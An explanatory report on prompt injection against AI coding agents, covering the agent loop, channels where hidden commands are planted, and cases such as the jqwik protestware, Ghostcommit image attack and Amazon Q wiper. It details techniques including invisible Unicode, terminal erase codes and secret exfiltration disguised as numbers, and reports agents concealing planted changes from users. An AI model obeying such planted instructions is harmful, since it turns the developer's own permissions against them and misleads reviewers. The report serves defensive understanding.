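# Hidden commands that hijack AI coding assistants, and the case for separating development from production

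## What a coding agent reads, what it can do, and where software runs

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and some of those people write text meant for the agent. On 25 May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, released a version that, each time it ran, printed an order to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), control characters erased the order from a terminal before a person could see it, but the captured output that a coding agent receives still contained it in full. The order could have an effect only if the agent treated an English sentence in a test log as a command.

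Older assistants could have done little with that sentence. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates code completion, which proposes the next few lines, to 2020–2022 and chat assistants to 2022–2024. It places agents with access to files, the web and the shell (the command line) in the period since. A bad suggestion from a completion tool stays on the screen until a programmer accepts it, but an agent can run a bad command before anyone has looked at it.

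### The working loop

A language model only turns text into more text, so a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions for the model, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the current permissions and the folder the agent is working in, any guidance from the user's configuration, and finally the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request such as "run this command and report the output". After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

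*How Claude Code works*, from Anthropic, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as its worked example. The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read those, edit them, and run the tests again. Apart from the user's four words, nearly everything the model works from arrives through tools. A line like jqwik's would come in with the error output, when the agent is looking for clues about what to do next.

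A model's context is the text available to it at any moment, and the context window is the context's maximum size. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's context includes the conversation so far, file contents, command outputs, notes saved from earlier sessions, system instructions, and CLAUDE.md. CLAUDE.md is an instruction file, which is a project file that agents read as guidance from the project's owner.

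Text that enters the context tends to stay there. Codex resends the whole history with every query, so each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and a planted sentence that the agent picked up in its second command is still in the prompt at its fortieth. When the conversation approaches the context limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session can disappear then, and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md. A developer who typed "leave the live database alone" two hours ago therefore can't be certain that the instruction is still in the context.

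### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness labels what it sends. In Codex, each message has a role, which Bolin says indicates how much weight the content should have. The roles, in decreasing priority, are system, developer, user, and assistant. Command output is also labeled. When the agent in Bolin's example reads a README file (a project's introductory page), the text comes back as an item marked as the result of a tool call.

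Giving some of these items more weight does not separate them from the rest. Before the model runs, the server combines them all into a single prompt and converts it into a single sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for fragments of text. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, write that the model receives instructions and data in the same stream and has no reliable mechanism for telling them apart. Databases once had a similar problem, when programs pasted visitors' input straight into their queries and visitors typed in fragments of query language. The fix was to send the query and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Ordinary language models have no equivalent separation.

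A coding agent that ignored every instruction the user didn't type would be a poor one, because much of useful programming work consists of acting on text that somebody else wrote. An error message may recommend installing a missing package, or a README may explain how to build the project, and these instructions are usually good ones. The model therefore has to judge which instructions are fair guidance for the task, and an attacker writes instructions designed to pass that judgment.

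Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model's own input. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) found that simple handwritten inputs were enough for two such attacks on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most widely deployed model. Goal hijacking makes the model drop its assigned task for one the attacker chooses, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the instructions that the application's developer gave it. Since the attacker is the one typing, the typical victim is the company that runs the application.

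Indirect prompt injection places an attacker's instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that an attacker needs no access to the conversation, only to a web page, email or code file that the model is likely to retrieve, and they compared a model processing such text to a computer running arbitrary code. Most of their demonstrations used Microsoft's Bing Chat and mock applications built on GPT-4. They also tested GitHub Copilot, then a completion tool, by planting instructions in a comment inside a software package. The attack worked, but it was very sensitive to context and considerably less effective when the comment was inside a larger application. This was limited evidence about coding tools, but it showed that planted instructions could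 reach them, and such tools have since gained the ability to run shell commands.

The most important attacks on coding agents are indirect. Many use a hidden command, which is an injected instruction placed where an agent will read it but a person normally will not see it.

### Where software runs

How much damage a hijacked agent can do depends on which machines it can reach. Software teams usually keep several separate sets of them.

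The development environment is the machines, accounts and data that programmers use to write and test software. It includes their laptops and often a small database of invented customers. Things break there all the time, and rebuilding them takes an afternoon. The production environment serves real users, with the real database, payment system and customer records. Many teams also run a staging environment, a close imitation of production where they rehearse releases. Staging is supposed to be expendable, but teams sometimes fill it with copies of real data to make the rehearsal realistic, and then a leak from staging is as bad as a leak from production.

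Code moves between these environments through the build pipeline, which automatically tests, packages and releases it. The pipeline is also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous deployment. When a programmer submits a change, the pipeline runs the tests on a fresh machine. If they pass and any required reviewers agree, it packages the result and installs it in staging or production. The pipeline therefore has to run newly submitted code and, at some stage, hold the credentials for production, and a careless setup does both on the same machine.

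Those keys are credentials, meaning passwords, cryptographic keys and tokens that let whoever holds them act on a system. A token is a long string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and the receiving system does not check how the program got it. The boundary between development and production therefore depends on where the credentials are stored. If a developer's laptop has the production database password in a configuration file, an agent on that laptop can reach production, even if the company's network diagram shows the two as separate.

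Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the permissions the task needs. An agent that fixes failing tests needs to read and write one project folder and run the test command. It doesn't need the production password or a token that can publish releases.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

In practice an agent usually starts with far more than that. A program that a developer launches normally runs under the developer's own account and can use whatever that account can, including saved cloud logins and the keys for connecting to other servers. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command the user could run. Permission settings and sandboxes (enclosures that limit which files and network addresses a program can reach) can narrow this access, but their coverage varies. The Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Bolin notes that tools a user connects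 through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

Agents also run in the build pipeline, rather than on a developer's laptop. GitHub hosts the code for a large share of the world's software projects. Nakibly and Babo describe agents there that sort incoming bug reports, others that review proposed changes, and others that run in the pipeline with a shell and often with access to its tokens and secrets. Many of these agents start when anyone with an account opens a bug report.

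Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. The program holds legitimate authority from one party, and another party who lacks that authority tricks it into using it. The standard example is a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler has permission to write to the system's billing file because it records usage there. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save some output and gives the billing file as the destination. The compiler writes the output there and wipes out the billing records. No break-in was needed, because the user was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

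A hijacked coding agent fits the pattern closely. The attacker supplies an instruction, and the agent carries it out with the permissions of the developer's account. When the resulting command reaches a database, the database runs it because the credential is valid, and the access log records it under the developer's name.

Who can attack whom this way depends on who writes a text and whose agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo contrast two places on GitHub. A project's maintainers write its README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Anyone with an account can write a bug report or comment, and the maintainers' own agents read it, often with access to the project's credentials. Bug reports and comments are therefore much more attractive to an outside attacker.

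### Kinds of harm, and the difference between an attack and a mistake

Maloyan and Namiot sort attackers' objectives into five classes: stealing data, inserting malicious or vulnerable code, gaining higher privileges, disrupting work, and keeping long-term access. Higher privileges and long-term access are mostly means to other ends, and the eventual harm to the victim is destruction, theft or alteration of code.

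Destruction means losing files, databases or running services. How much harm this does depends heavily on where it happens and what backups exist. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so the user can restore it, but Anthropic states that no such checkpoint exists for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Theft means copying out source code, customer data or credentials. Backups can't reverse it, and a stolen credential can lead to further harm in systems the agent never accessed. Alteration means writing a weakness or a back door into the code. It is the hardest of the three to notice because nothing visibly breaks. If reviewers miss the change, the build pipeline carries it into production as part of an ordinary release, so even an agent with no production access can do harm there.

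An agent can also do any of this with no attacker involved. It may misread a request, confuse the test database with the live one, and delete the wrong tables. The command and the damage can be identical to those of an attack, so an investigator has to check the context to see whether somebody else's instruction led the agent to run the command. Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn somebody else's agent against the people it works for, whoever wrote it. A developer who plants a command in a private project to test it is not attacking anybody. The jqwik line does count as an attack under this definition, even though its author regarded it as open protest.

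Attacks and mistakes call for different evidence. A team can estimate how often an agent makes mistakes by watching it do ordinary work. But an attacker chooses the wording and the target and tries again after a failure, so a low rate of accidents gives little assurance about attacks. Similarly, a report that an agent accidentally wiped a live database is good evidence of what its permissions allowed, but not that text from an attacker could have made it do so. Restricting permissions helps in both cases, because a database will reject commands from an agent that has no credential for it, whether they result from a mistake or an attack.

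## Where hidden commands are planted and how they escape notice

An outsider who wants to hijack a coding agent has to get text into its context, and can plant that text in many places. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in build pipelines, lists the descriptions that outside contributors write for pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files), issues (bug reports and requests) filed by anonymous users, comments in third-party code, and web pages that an agent fetches. The table below adds several more. Agents have no fixed scale of trust, so the last column describes how they tend to behave, and a given agent may be more or less cautious.

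| Channel | Who can write there | When the agent reads it | How the agent tends to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, and any program running in the project folder | At the start of a session or task | As standing guidance from the project's owner |
| README | Maintainers and accepted contributors | When it explores or sets up a project | As directions for building and running the software |
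| Code comments and test files | The same people, and the authors of any borrowed code | When it opens the file | As information about the code |
| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, anyone with an account | When a maintainer assigns one to it, or automatically on arrival | Often as the task itself |
| Dependency | The library's maintainers, or whoever takes over their account | When it installs, runs or inspects the library | As part of the project |
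| Program output | The author of any code that runs | Straight after a command | As a clue to what to do next |
| Error report from a monitoring service | Anyone who can send the service a report | When a developer asks it to fix open errors | As a diagnosis, sometimes with a cure attached |
| Image | Anyone who can get a file into the repository | When a task or another file points to it | Often like the text that pointed to it |

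### Instruction files

Teams write files like AGENTS.md for agents to follow, so these files are the best place to plant a command. An outsider can propose a change to one and hope a maintainer accepts it, or publish an instruction file that looks useful and wait for developers to copy it into their own projects.

A malicious dependency, a library by other people that a project downloads and runs, requires no such cooperation. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers used one against OpenAI's Codex. They wrote a tiny Go program that printed "Hello, World!" and relied on a library that appeared only to return whatever text it received. When the library ran, it checked for an environment variable, a named setting that programs can look up, which indicated that it was running inside Codex. On an ordinary developer's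 machine, the variable was missing and the library did nothing harmful. Inside Codex, it wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project folder.

The user asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". Codex built the project, which ran the library, and then found the new instruction file and followed it. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute pause at the start of any Go program, to give these instructions precedence over the user's request, and not to mention the pause in the summary or the pull request. Codex added the pause, along with an injection of its own: a code comment instructing any AI that summarized the change not to mention the pause.

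OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA concedes that the library's author must already be able to run code in the project. The attacker could therefore have used the library to edit the greeting program directly, but would have had more trouble controlling how the change looked to a reviewer. Redirecting the agent lets the attacker shape the pull request too, and the planted file told the agent to give it a title about the greeting.

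### READMEs, comments and test files

An attacker rarely controls the README of a well-known project, but anyone can start a new project and write anything in its README. The hard part is then getting a developer to download the project and let an agent set it up.

Wiz, a cloud-security company, built a project of this kind and published the results in July 2026. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) explains that the README asked for one line to be added to a settings file. This looks like an ordinary setup step, so a developer could read the whole README without noticing anything wrong. But the line was the attacker's key, and the settings file was really a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another file. It led to the list of keys that can log in to the developer's computer. Six popular assistants had the flaw, though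 there is no sign that anyone has used it outside research.

Comments in source code carry less authority than a README. The comment that Greshake and colleagues planted for GitHub Copilot in 2023 lost much of its effect inside a larger application. Newer agents read far more code at a time, sometimes to assess it. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes prompt injections spread across a library's source code and aimed at agents checking that library for security problems. The institute got Claude Code and Codex to run its own code, using several recent Claude models and GPT-5.5. The attack needed no instruction file or added plugin, only each product's mode for working with fewer interruptions. It targets developers who are careful enough to have an agent inspect an unfamiliar library before relying on it.

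Attackers can also plant commands in test files, because an agent fixing a failing test has to read the test and any sample data the test loads.

### Issues and pull requests

When a maintainer assigns a stranger's issue to an agent, the text of the issue becomes the agent's task, so the agent can't treat it as background the way it can a comment in a source file. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated this with GitHub's Copilot agent. The firm wrote an issue for an open-source project that led Copilot to insert a back door into the software once a maintainer assigned it the issue.

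In that case, the attacker needs a maintainer to find the issue worth fixing, so the visible part has to read like a sensible request. Some agents in build pipelines start as soon as an issue or pull request arrives, so the attacker doesn't need to convince a maintainer.

### Program output and error reports

Developers seldom think of a program's output as something an outsider wrote, although every library in a project can add to it.

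Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes how researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network used an error message to trick a coding agent into running malicious code. Their README held normal setup steps. The package failed on first use and displayed a message recommending an initialization command, which an agent trying to get the project working would run. The command looked up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and executed whatever the record contained. In the demonstration, this gave the attacker a live command line on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The harmful code was never in the repository, so human reviewers, scanners and the agent itself could not have found it there.

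Error reports can come from outsiders. The service Sentry collects crash reports from live software. A web page that uses it to report crashes in visitors' browsers has to contain a key that can send reports but not read them. Sentry documents this key as safe to publish. Anyone who looks at the page's source can therefore copy the key and report a crash that never happened.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack built by Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, that hides a command in a forged error report. The attacker sends Sentry a report with text formatted to look identical to Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer later asks an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the report through the Model Context Protocol, finds a command where Sentry's guidance would normally be, and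 runs it with the developer's privileges. The attacker needs no account on the victim's systems and never contacts the developer. Tenet called the attack "agentjacking".

Tenet reported success in 85% of its tests across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and said it had confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets. The agents ran the command even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also counted at least 2,388 organizations with keys that an attacker could use to submit a forged report. That count is limited evidence of risk, because a forged report does nothing until an agent reads it, and many of those organizations may not have connected an agent to Sentry. The success rate is more worrying. A command in an error report is hard to recognize as an attack because error reports are meant to help people fix things.

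### HTML comments and invisible characters

Most of the text in these attacks could sit in plain view because it looked ordinary. If the text would alarm a reader, the attacker has to hide it from people but not from the agent. This is often easy, because people see what a browser, editor or terminal displays, while an agent usually receives the underlying characters.

The simplest place to hide a command is an HTML comment. People write GitHub issues and READMEs in Markdown, a formatting language that allows HTML comments, which browsers don't display. An agent that receives the raw text also receives the comments. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, hid instructions for GitHub's Copilot agent this way. A maintainer who read such an issue on the website and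 assigned it to Copilot would have seen only the harmless part.

A person can see a hidden comment by opening the raw text, but usually has no reason to. Even then, finding a comment is little evidence of an attack, because many projects put comments in their issue templates to explain how to fill in the form.

Invisible characters can hide a command even from someone who reads the raw text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, includes characters that have no visible shape. Some control how neighboring letters join, and others set whether text runs from left to right or from right to left. One block, the tag characters, contains an invisible counterpart to each letter of the English alphabet, so an attacker can spell out a sentence that most editors don't display. The model's software converts the characters' numbers into tokens whether or not the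 characters are displayed, and some models can recover the sentence from those tokens.

Pillar Security applied this to coding tools in March 2025 with an attack it named the Rules File Backdoor. It put invisible characters into the instruction files of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which were then usually called rules files. In its demonstration, a developer asked for a simple web page, and the assistant added a script from an address the attacker controlled. The hidden text also included an instruction not to mention the script, and the assistant's reply left it out. Both vendors said users were responsible for reviewing the assistant's suggestions. A few weeks later, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

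The warning did not solve the problem, because an agent doesn't read files through GitHub's website. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Google's coding agent Jules followed invisible instructions. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, traces the weakness to Gemini, the model Jules runs on, and describes the likely victim as someone who tells Jules to work on an issue that looks harmless. Deleting every invisible character before the model sees it would help, but Persian and several Indian scripts need invisible joining characters for correct spelling, and some emoji depend on them too.

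### Terminal codes and the jqwik release

A terminal treats some of the characters it receives as instructions for the display. Programs use them to color a warning or redraw a progress bar. When the instruction is to erase a line, the line disappears from the terminal, but a program that captures the output stores the line along with the characters that were meant to erase it.

The jqwik message that told agents to delete tests and code depended on this difference. According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), version 1.10.0 contained a new method named printMessageForCodingAgents. It printed the message, then twice printed the code for erasing the current line and the character that returns the cursor to the start. The message remained in the output that agents capture, the logs of build servers, and the test panels of code editors.

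Johannes Link, jqwik's maintainer, wrote the method and released it through the normal process. Scanners for malicious packages look for behavior such as unexpected network connections and changes to files, but the new code only printed a line of text.

On 27 May 2026, two days after the release, the Java developer Ramon Batllet noticed a strange line in a build log. Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates to dependencies, had just brought in the new version. Batllet decompiled the package, turning it back into readable code, and found the print instructions there. He reported them to jqwik and the Claude Code project.

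In the encounter that Snyk documents, Claude Code flagged the instruction the first time it ran the tests, refused to act on it and traced it to the library. The headline of Jacobs's article, *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, says the trick almost worked, but the article describes no agent that deleted anything, and Snyk judged the real impact to be limited. This is still weak evidence that agents are safe from planted output. The order was blunt and opened with a variant of the phrase that gave Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 paper its title, so a model that has learned to recognize any prompt injection at all should recognize this one.

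Link considers generative AI unethical and believes a project is entitled to oppose it. Jacobs summarizes Link's earlier argument that the technology's energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and unresolved intellectual-property problems outweigh its benefits. Link regarded the line as open resistance, and jqwik's user guide described erasing it as a courtesy to human readers. According to Snyk, the release notes did not mention the hidden behavior at first, and Link revised them after the backlash to disclose it and to say that AI agents should not use jqwik.

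Batllet objected that the order was as destructive as it could be, with no way to opt out and no request to warn the user first, though he did not object to the wish to keep agents away. He argued that an agent has no interests of its own, so the loss would fall on the person whose work it deleted. HD Moore, the chief executive of the security company runZero, acknowledged that developers had planted destructive code for political reasons before. He thought this case was meaner because Link had hidden the message and the order covered tests that users had written themselves. OSnews was more sympathetic to Link and complained that an AI had written the long posts objecting to the line. Link told reporters that he was receiving threats and would not comment further before seeing a lawyer.

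The message in version 1.10.1, released soon afterwards, tells agents not to use the library and to disregard jqwik's test results, but no longer orders them to delete anything. The erasing now happens only if a user switches it on. Snyk still counts the new message as a prompt injection, though a harmless one. It is still awkward for anyone whose agent obeys it, since an agent that disregards its test results can't tell whether its changes work.

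### Text inside images

Many current models can read words in pictures. Tools that search for suspicious phrases usually can't, or they rely on optical character recognition, older software that turns pictures of text into characters.

The security company DeepKeep exploited that gap in an attack called InkJect. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that DeepKeep put instructions into an image in a public repository, sometimes as white text on a white background. (The two whites must differ slightly, or the image file would hold no trace of the letters, but the difference is too small for people to notice.) Skewing the text defeated character recognition, but the models could still read it. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page and referred the model to the repository. The model built the page and silently added a login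 system with an administrator's account for the attacker. According to DeepKeep, models that would refuse the same instruction in writing carried it out when it came in an image. The susceptible models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

### Ghostcommit

An attacker doesn't need faint or crooked lettering if nobody opens the image. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, showed this on 11 July 2026 with an attack called Ghostcommit. They titled their disclosure *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.*

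Researchers first used a pull request to tell agents, in plain text, to copy out a project's secrets, according to *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images* from Cyber Security News. Two AI reviewing tools, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged it as highly severe, so the researchers split the attack between two files. They used an AGENTS.md file to tell agents to derive a "build constant", a fixed value that goes into the program, from a specification in an image. They put the actual instructions in the image, an ordinary PNG file, as readable text.

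The rest of the disguise, as Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026) describes it, was a fabricated 50-line program for checking the constant and a fake report on a past incident, both in the same pull request. A reviewing tool may flag a rule that nothing else in the project supports, and these files made the rule appear to have support. With them in place, each part of the pull request looked like routine maintenance.

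Neither reviewing tool flagged the image this time. CodeRabbit's default settings exclude PNG files, and Bugbot returned no findings. The researchers then wrote the words "malicious prompt injection" in the image, and both tools passed it again. A human reviewer could have caught the attack by opening the image, but NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* points out that an image appears in a list of changes only as a binary file, which reviewers typically don't open.

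The ASSET group examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 of the most active public repositories and found that 73% of those merged into the main version of the code had received no substantive review by a person or a bot. Many of these presumably came from regular contributors, whom maintainers watch less closely than strangers, so an unknown attacker probably has a lower chance of avoiding review.

After the merge, nothing happens until a developer asks an agent for something unrelated, such as a module that keeps track of tokens. The agent reads AGENTS.md, which directs it to the image. The image contains instructions to read .env, a file that commonly holds passwords and keys, and to write each byte as a number in the new code. Developers normally keep .env out of the shared repository, but the numbers go in with the rest of the module. In one run with Cursor and Claude Sonnet, the agent wrote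 the entire file as 311 numbers. Programs that search code for leaked passwords missed the secrets because these programs do not convert lists of numbers back into text. Once the developer publishes the module, the attacker can decode the secrets from the public code.

The researchers tried eleven combinations of coding tool and model, with ten runs of each, and the tool mattered more than the model. A separate post by Hyrax (2026) gives the versions. Cursor leaked the file in every run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and its own Composer-2, as did Google's Antigravity with Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus in Antigravity wrote out the secrets, then detected the trick and deleted them before finishing. Claude Code refused with every model the group tried, including the Sonnet model that leaked the file in the other two tools.

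Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) attributes the difference to the harness, which controls which files are loaded, which project rules are trusted and which safeguards apply. That fits the results, though they don't show which of these choices protected Claude Code. The refusal also doesn't extend to other channels. Claude Code was among the agents that ran commands from Tenet's forged error reports, and the AI Now Institute got past it with text scattered through a library's source code.

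## How a planted sentence becomes a destructive command

A planted sentence can delete a database or leak a password only if every step of the attack succeeds. The agent has to read the sentence, treat it as part of the task, pick a tool that can carry it out, and get past any request for approval. The resulting command then has to run with credentials that give access to something worth attacking.

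### What has to go right for the attacker

The agent has to read the planted text first. It reads an instruction file when somebody starts it in the folder, but a comment deep in the source code has no effect until the agent reads it during a task.

Once the agent has read the text, the user's request largely determines whether a planted instruction looks legitimate. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is just text to summarize, but if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a command. A lot of coding work is closer to the second request, since "set up this project" more or less means "do what the README tells you". *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) calls the result the Trusted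 Executor Dilemma, in which agents treat setup documents as trusted input and carry out harmful steps in them without checking what the steps are for.

An agent can also carry out the attacker's order along with the user's. In one case that Chang and colleagues analyze, a user asked an agent to deal with an issue in a public GitHub repository. The issue led the agent to copy information from the user's private repositories and publish it in a pull request as part of resolving the issue. A user who checked only whether the agent had dealt with the issue would have been satisfied.

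The agent also needs a tool that can do the damage. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness that resists prompt injection, sorts tools by whether they read files, write files or run shell commands. The shell is by far the broadest, because an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install packages. Some attacks would still be possible without the shell. Chang and colleagues describe an instruction in a spreadsheet cell that made a model include other customers' data in its answer, encoded as a terminal control code. The model only produced text, but the Terminal program on the user's Mac interpreted the code and sent the data out in a network request.

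Many agents ask the user before running a risky command. The attack continues if the user has turned these prompts off, if the user approves the command, or if the harness treats the command as needing no approval. Anthropic fixed a flaw of the last kind in June 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a security blog's account of the flaw, injected commands could send keys out of the developer's machine inside Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, and Claude Code ran them without asking. Newer modes leave many of these decisions to a classifier, a model that judges which commands are safe enough to run without approval. The AI Now Institute's attack on agents that check unfamiliar libraries worked in those modes.

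Finally, the command runs with whatever credentials the developer's account holds. The command also has to work, which is the condition that was not met in the Amazon case.

### Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0

Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant, has an extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. In July 2025 Amazon shipped a version of that extension containing an order to wipe the user's computer and cloud account. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025).

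The attacker got in through the build pipeline. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, kept the extension's code in a public GitHub repository and built it with its own service, CodeBuild. According to an AWS bulletin (2025), anyone could submit a pull request, and if CodeBuild built it automatically, the submitted code ran in an environment that also held the repository's token. The code could extract the token by dumping the environment's memory. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the problem, and while investigating it, AWS found that somebody had already used it to take the token for two of its repositories.

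AWS acknowledges in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that this token was "inappropriately scoped", a failure of least privilege that occurred before any AI was involved. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository. A read-only token would have been nearly useless to the attacker, because the code was already public.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the next steps from public records. On Sunday 13 July the attacker put the destructive order into what looked like a backup copy of the extension's startup file. Twenty minutes later the attacker changed the packaging script on the main branch, the version of the code from which AWS makes its releases. The new script downloaded the fake backup from a tag (a named snapshot of the repository) and replaced the real startup file with it.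 The attacker gave this change the same description as somebody else's harmless change.

The script swapped the file only when a setting marked the build as production. Development and test builds kept the genuine file and behaved normally, so testing them would not have revealed the planted instruction. Reading the main branch would not have revealed it either, because that branch contained the downloader but not the text it fetched. The download address also looked safe, since it pointed to AWS's own repository.

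AWS released version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The planted code ran whenever a user launched the extension, and it tried to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with the attacker's order as the prompt. It also set two options, one that marked all of the agent's tools as trusted and one that stopped the agent from asking the user anything. According to Koi, a company that monitors software from extension marketplaces, the attacker ordered the agent to return the machine to a near-factory state, starting with the user's home directory. The agent was then supposed to look for saved AWS logins, use them to delete servers, stored files and user accounts, and continue until it had finished.

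The order would have reached the agent as though the user had typed it, so the attacker did not need to persuade the agent that a line in some file was relevant to its work. The approval step was already off, and the developer's own machine would have supplied the credentials. The attacker didn't need to know what any victim had stored in the cloud, because the agent was supposed to look that up. Koi thinks this makes such an attack worse than ordinary malware, which does only what its author has spelled out. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that AI was only "the bait" and that the real problem was a leaked credential. Moore is right about the cause, since anyone who can write to a product that updates itself on developers' machines can also ship a conventional wiper. With the agent, though, the attacker could write one paragraph of English and have it adapted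 to each victim's account.

The order never reached the agent. According to the official vulnerability record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the planted code ran at launch, but a syntax error prevented it from successfully calling the command-line agent. This explains why The Stack wrote that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines, while AWS wrote that it changed nothing there. The case therefore doesn't show whether Amazon Q would have obeyed. A model might well have refused such a blunt order to wipe everything.

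AWS removed the downloader on 18 July and released version 1.85.0 early the next morning. The new version came out about 31 hours after the bad one, according to Zenity's timestamps, but CyberInsider says the bad version was available for at least 48 hours. AWS published its security notice on 23 July, hours after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* made the story public.

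The attacker told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective", as a warning and a test of whether Amazon would own up. Amazon says a syntax error stopped the code and no customer resources were affected, but its notice does not address whether the error was deliberate. The Stack calls it "likely intentional". Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, described an attacker who waited for a Sunday, studied the build scripts and kept the malicious instruction out of the main branch. Somebody that careful could have introduced the error on purpose, but the only direct evidence of intent is the attacker's word.

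Other parts of the attacker's story are hard to check. The attacker described sending a pull request in late June from "a random account" and receiving "admin credentials on a silver platter". Zenity searched an archive of GitHub activity and found no June activity in that repository from the account behind the July changes, but the attacker may have used a different account. A pull request that extracted a token from the build system would fit both this story and Amazon's. However, Bargury said that nobody outside had seen it, and The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting traces of the incident.

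Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, disputed Amazon's assurance that no customer was harmed, because the attacker had instructed the agent to log its deletions in a temporary file on the victim's own machine, where Amazon couldn't look. This objection would be strong if the attack had worked on only some machines, but every copy of version 1.84.0 contained the same broken call. Quinn argued more persuasively in the newsletter that it doesn't matter whether the attacker meant to break the payload, because a stranger had put a destructive prompt into a shipping product. Amazon's checks didn't protect those users, who were safe only because the attacker had made a mistake or held back.

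### A planned error and a documented fix

In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) published an attack that was built around an error message and needed no stolen token. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes the full sequence and shows how little the agent had to get wrong for the attack to work.

A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The initialization command in the error message also appeared in the setup notes, so the agent ran it. The command started a script that fetched the DNS record, supposedly a configuration value, and executed it, which gave the attacker a live shell on the developer's machine. The developer saw two messages saying that the platform was initializing and that the environment was ready.

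Each of the agent's decisions was reasonable. It chose to fix an error in the documented way, not to open a connection to a stranger, and the harmful command was three steps removed from that choice. An approval prompt would have shown the initialization command, which looks harmless. To see the danger, a person would have had to open the script and then look up the DNS record, which the attacker can change at any time without changing the repository.

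From the shell, the attacker could read every secret in the developer's environment, including cloud keys and GitHub tokens, and install a back door before disconnecting. To get this far, the attacker needed the developer to choose the attacker's project, the harness to let the agent run the setup command, and the machine to be able to reach the attacker's server. Hall and Engelbrecht report one successful demonstration but no success rate.

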